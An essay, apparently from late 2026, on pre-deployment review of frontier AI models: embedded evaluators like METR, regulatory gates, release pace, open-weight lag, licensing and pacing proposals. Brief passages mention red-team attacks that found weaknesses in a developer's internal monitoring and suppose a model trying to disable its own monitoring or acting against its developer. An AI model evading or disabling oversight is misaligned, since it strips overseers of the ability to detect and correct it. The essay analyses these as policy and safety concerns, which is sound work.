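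If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than METR's, but they are a poor substitute for embedded evaluators. The Commission has no resident examiners in AI companies, so it must first learn that something needs investigating. If an evaluation then took a year, the model would be near the end of the typical 14-month service life. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which leaves much of the harm before release outside its scope.

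### The limits of embedded evaluators

#### Access by consent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff and, in Gyges's view, too little independence. The first point is hard to dispute, since METR can publish a warning but cannot order Anthropic to delay a model or stop using one internally. A company that expelled METR would damage its own reputation. This gives METR some influence, though probably the least when a great deal of money depends on a launch.

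Gyges understates what publication can do, though. METR's report made the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates widely known and prompted questions from a parliamentary committee. Bank examiners can issue orders, but they generally can't publish what they find.

#### Closeness to the company

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see problems as the staff do. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably not meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

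METR has other sources of money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to turn down payment from developers. Accenture's position is less clear. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund such work independently.

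Bank regulators use rules to keep examiners from getting too close to the banks they supervise. A senior examiner generally has to wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank he or she supervised, and an examiner who accepts a gift from such a bank can go to prison. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are sensible, but they depend only on a company's agreement with its evaluators, whereas the bank rules are law.

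#### Too few people

In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase. They failed to stop trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion, partly because regulators had not placed any examiners in the unit that made the trades. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Small teams have to choose where to look, and OpenAI's pilots limit them to an agreed scope.

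A few people can still find important faults. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI later that year. But both companies rely on METR, so if it misses a kind of danger at one, it may well miss it at the other.

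The supply of other experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. By the time the report appeared, one of its 13 writers worked for Anthropic and one of its five advisers worked for OpenAI. A government that wanted to hire its own examiners would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

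### Whether supervision needs a gate behind it

Supervision can shorten a check at launch, because people who have followed a model through training need less time to examine the final version. It can also catch problems that no launch check would. But it doesn't determine what happens if the developer disagrees with the supervisors' findings. For banks, reactors and airliners, an authority can refuse or withdraw permission, and supervisors can appeal to it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether to release a model.

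That is a strong reason to back embedded evaluators with binding power, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that such power is not enough. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls, to keep them from hesitating. This did not help with Silicon Valley Bank because most of its bond losses did not count against its official capital, so it appeared well capitalised until shortly before it failed.

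An AI regulator could similarly agree with a developer, before training starts, which findings would require it to restrict a model until someone had fixed the problem. One trigger might be evidence, confirmed by two separate teams, that the model had tried to disable its monitoring. The regulator would also have to keep the right to act on unlisted dangers.

The regulator would also need to be able to intervene before the public launch. Otherwise, a developer could use a model internally for months after supervisors had warned about it. A better first checkpoint would be when a developer gives a new model to its own staff or lets it work on training its successor. Supervisors could do a short check then and use what they learned to plan the longer one before release.

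## Whether fast release cycles rule out thorough review

A checkpoint before release is useful only if developers can afford to stop there. Some people in business and policy doubt that they can, because new models arrive so quickly. The full argument has three steps:

1. A thorough review of a model takes longer than the time until the next model.
2. Nobody can hold a release for that long, because American rivals, foreign developers or open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would overtake it.
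3. A review must therefore be either shallow or obsolete by the time it ends.

### Who makes the argument

Several people hold parts of this view. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that checking models before launch could slow innovation to "the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks" and that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt America's chances in the AI race. Castro comes closer to the full argument, since Krishna accepts quick reviews.

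In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the meeting of AI and politics to the hobbits' dealings with Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But Amodei also wants compulsory testing, so he shares the worry about speed without accepting that fast release cycles rule out thorough review.

A law that made every American developer wait would keep them from losing ground to American rivals during review, but it would not answer the other objections to a long review. If the law held each new model for six months, developers would keep training, and by the time the regulator approved a model, its maker would have several better ones in-house. Foreign developers would not have to wait, and some of them publish weights that no regulator can recall. The regulator might then spend six months reviewing a model with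 abilities that criminals could already get from a downloaded one, while more dangerous models went unexamined.

### How many reviews can run at once

Some reviews can be finished between releases, but others take too long. The hypothetical 30-day testing schedule takes 27 days, less than the median of six weeks between a developer's main releases. A laboratory trial with human participants takes at least 14 weeks, and a review like NuScale's takes years.

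Even a review that outlasts the gap between models does not stop reviewers from keeping up, because they can work on several models at once. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the number:

reviews open at once = releases per year × length of a review in years

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made 27 main releases between January and early December 2026, or about 30 a year. If each review took six months, 30 × 0.5 = 15 reviews would be open at any time. With 20 full-time testers on each, the agency would need 300 testers. That would be hard in such a small field, but it is a problem of hiring, training and money. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Forbes, though they were probably much smaller than a six-month review by 20 people.

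Little's law describes long-run averages and assumes that reviewers finish as many reviews as they start. If the agency had only enough staff to finish 20 reviews a year, the queue would grow by ten models a year. After three years, 30 models would be waiting, and a new arrival would wait 18 months before its six-month review began, for a total of two years.

Hiring more reviewers would clear the backlog, but each review would still take six months. Once the system was running, the public would still get about 30 new models a year, each six months later than without review. At the median pace, a developer would have about four models under review at once, and it would probably stop submitting those that a better model was about to replace. The number of releases therefore depends partly on how long review takes. Developers release small improvements every few weeks partly because doing so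 is easy, and they would make fewer, larger releases if each one meant a long wait.

### Reviewing only the large steps

A regulator could also save the long review for models that can do something new. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes a testing period only for models with "materially new capabilities". The June executive order similarly sets a threshold for covered frontier models.

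The table shows how the workload would change if one release in five needed the full six-month review and the rest got a 30-day check.

| Policy | Reviews a year | Length of each | Open at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review of every release | 30 | 6 months | 15 |
| Full review of one in five | 6 | 6 months | 3 |
| Short check of the others | 24 | 30 days | 2 |

The number of open reviews falls from 15 to five, and four in five releases come out within a month. The difficulty is identifying the remaining releases that need a full review. A developer that wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe a large advance as a small one. A quick benchmark can also miss a large advance. AISI found that the same models looked seven times more capable at hacking when it used a bigger computing budget. The short check would therefore need a generous computing budget, and the regulator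 would need the power to turn it into a full review.

Selective review also does not ease the conflict between fast release and thorough review for the models it selects. Customers most want these models, and rivals are most eager to beat them, so the second premise matters most in their case.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

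Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the withdrawal. In the 19 days after it, neither OpenAI nor Google made a main release, so neither overtook Anthropic with a new model, though some customers may have switched to an existing one. This is only one short case, but it counts against the idea that any pause is fatal.

The Mythos recall is better evidence that the government can stop a release than that it can review one. The models were already public, and the administration did not finish its testing framework until August. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) saw the recall as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system.

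R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, as saying that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Whether or not he was right about the motive, such suspicions are hard to disprove when the government can delay releases without a published standard. Conner points out that, because the framework is unpublished, outsiders do not know which models it covers. A company that doesn't know whether its model is covered can't plan for a delay, which makes even a short review more disruptive.

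### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic's next delays were voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three measures:

- Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.
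- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

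Anthropic thus decided that it could pause pretraining despite being in a close race. It had some room to do so because its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on one broad index in early December. The measures are only days old, and Anthropic can drop them at any time. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, although METR's staff inside the company might be able to.

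#### How little the training delay changes

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

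The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

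These estimates suggest that a developer can put off a training run for six weeks and delay overall progress by only days. If so, a developer that waits a few weeks for a review should lose little technical ground, as long as its research continues. This inference is indirect, because the estimates concern when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how Anthropic would rank against its rivals. The company would also lose sales during the review. Still, if a six-week delay hardly affects the pace of AI, a 30-day review is unlikely to ruin the company that waits for it.

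### The open-weight lag

If a regulator delays a model's release to prevent misuse, the delay helps at most until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, and that export controls then help only at certain chokepoints.

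*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on an index of general ability. It counted the days from when a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights came out. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

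Suppose a regulator had held Fable 5.1 back from its actual launch date of 1 September. A 30-day hold would have ended 34 days before Kimi's weights came out, a 90-day hold 26 days after, and a six-month hold almost four months after. During that last period, the public could have downloaded Kimi, a model of similar ability without Anthropic's safeguards, but could not have used Fable 5.1, which has them.

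The lag between open-weight and frontier models is longer for hacking, the ability that most worries the US government. Epoch AI estimated it at 6-7 months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and a separate AISI estimate put it at four months (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Epoch AI also has an average lag for general ability since January.

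| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), on release | General | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo (US), 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| Most capable models, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 (China), October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
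| Leading models tested by AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | The Decoder |

AISI estimated the hacking lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap it found may have narrowed too. AISI warned that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The general figure depends heavily on the test. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so Raschka's method would give a lag of 43 days on that index. But *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Raschka's three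 months could be nearly six.

#### What the lag does and does not limit

The lag mainly limits how much delaying a release can do to prevent misuse. It matters less when reviewers are checking whether a model would act against its own developer or has a fault that would harm the developer's customers, because a rival's open model does not remove either danger.

The lag also depends on what American companies do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less advanced methods to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

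For example, suppose Chinese open models trail public American ones by three months and the United States delays every release by two. If Chinese developers depend entirely on American releases, their models also come two months later and the gap stays at three months. If they don't depend on American releases at all, the gap shrinks to one month. Their actual dependence is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it. A delay that applied only to public releases would not prevent theft from inside the companies, so better security for the weights would matter as much as the length of the review.

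The second premise is therefore true only for long reviews. A one-month review is shorter than every lag estimated in the table. A six-month review is longer than all the estimated lags in general ability and about as long as the lag in hacking.

### A review of days or weeks

Krishna's few weeks would allow more than a superficial check. With early access to the model, the hypothetical test schedule ended on day 19, just within the two or three weeks that Ball and Frazier suggest. Without early access, testers would have to drop or shorten some tests, most likely the long agent tasks.

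Ball and Frazier would also use the time to prepare defenses. If CAISI found that a model could break into important systems, it could warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. If that agency's director judged a serious incident imminent, the director could draw on a federal fund to help local governments and companies look for weak points. Ball and Frazier give the example of a powerful hacking model released days before an election, when officials would have no time to prepare.

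They wanted the arrangement to be voluntary because they doubted that the president could compel it. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the government gather information from industry, but they thought none of its powers applied well to handing over an AI model. Five weeks after they published this in May, the Commerce Department used export controls, which their article doesn't discuss.

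A voluntary review window is weak because a developer in a hurry can skip it. Ball and Frazier expect companies to cooperate because they want to avoid bad headlines and a compulsory system. The second motive applies only while a compulsory system is a realistic threat.

### Licences

Others want to make review compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls for compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations that they license. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public".

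Under Amodei's wording, the government would apparently have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block a model, so the developer could go ahead if testers ran out of time with a question still open. A reactor licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Under a similar licence for AI models, an open question would keep the model off the market, so the developer could no longer gain by leaving testers too little time.

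The best objection to full licensing is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Lifland accepts that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science, but prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the risks. For now, his group opposes tying the pace of development to safety cases. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the promise of a viable safety case easier to game than a numerical limit.

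A regulator that demanded an impossible proof would either block every release or end up accepting weak proofs. It could avoid this by starting with narrower claims that testers can check, such as the claim that a model's safeguards withstand a specified attack by outside experts. Forbes recommends that Congress define which models need review and set time limits, and warns against reviews without clear standards or rights of appeal. Published standards and a right of appeal would also partly answer Thierer's objection.

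### Pacing by agreement

A third group would slow model development instead of speeding up reviews. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development. Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

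Pacing releases would weaken the first premise directly. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each made one main release every six months, for a total of six a year. If each review took six months, three would be open at a time, and a developer's previous model would clear review just as its next one was ready.

Nobody has settled what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues think such limits would be useful but less so than others, partly because developers could evade them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose independent audits of how companies use their computing power and a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion",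 a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

A limit on computing power does not establish whether a particular model is safe, so reviewers would still have to examine the model. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also raise antitrust problems. Ball and Frazier, who were not discussing a slowdown, mention that the Defense Production Act allows some voluntary arrangements that might otherwise break antitrust law.

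Supporters of pacing disagree about how far to go. Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe response is to stop the car. In Häggström's view, 14 days would barely slow AI development.

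### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of this dispute is about facts. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", apparently within the time an American slowdown could provide. If so, a few months of well-used delay could matter a great deal. Lifland thinks learning how to align superintelligent AI will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, in which case no review of a single model will be enough without an international agreement.

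People also disagree about how China would respond to an American slowdown and how quickly open-weight models would catch up. If American companies delayed their releases for several months and open-weight models remained just as far behind, that would support the view that Chinese developers depend on American models. If the lag shrank by the full length of the delay, that would strengthen Krishna's case for quick reviews.

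Better measurements would not settle who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Someone could accept all of Amodei's estimates and still think that an elected government should decide, while Thierer might accept them and trust the companies more than that government.

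The burden of proof is partly a question of values too. When reviewers are unsure, either the developer and its customers have to wait or the public bears the risk of release. Two people could agree that a six-month hold would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand and delay useful medical research by six months, yet disagree about whether to impose it. Amodei, who wants AI to progress more slowly, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
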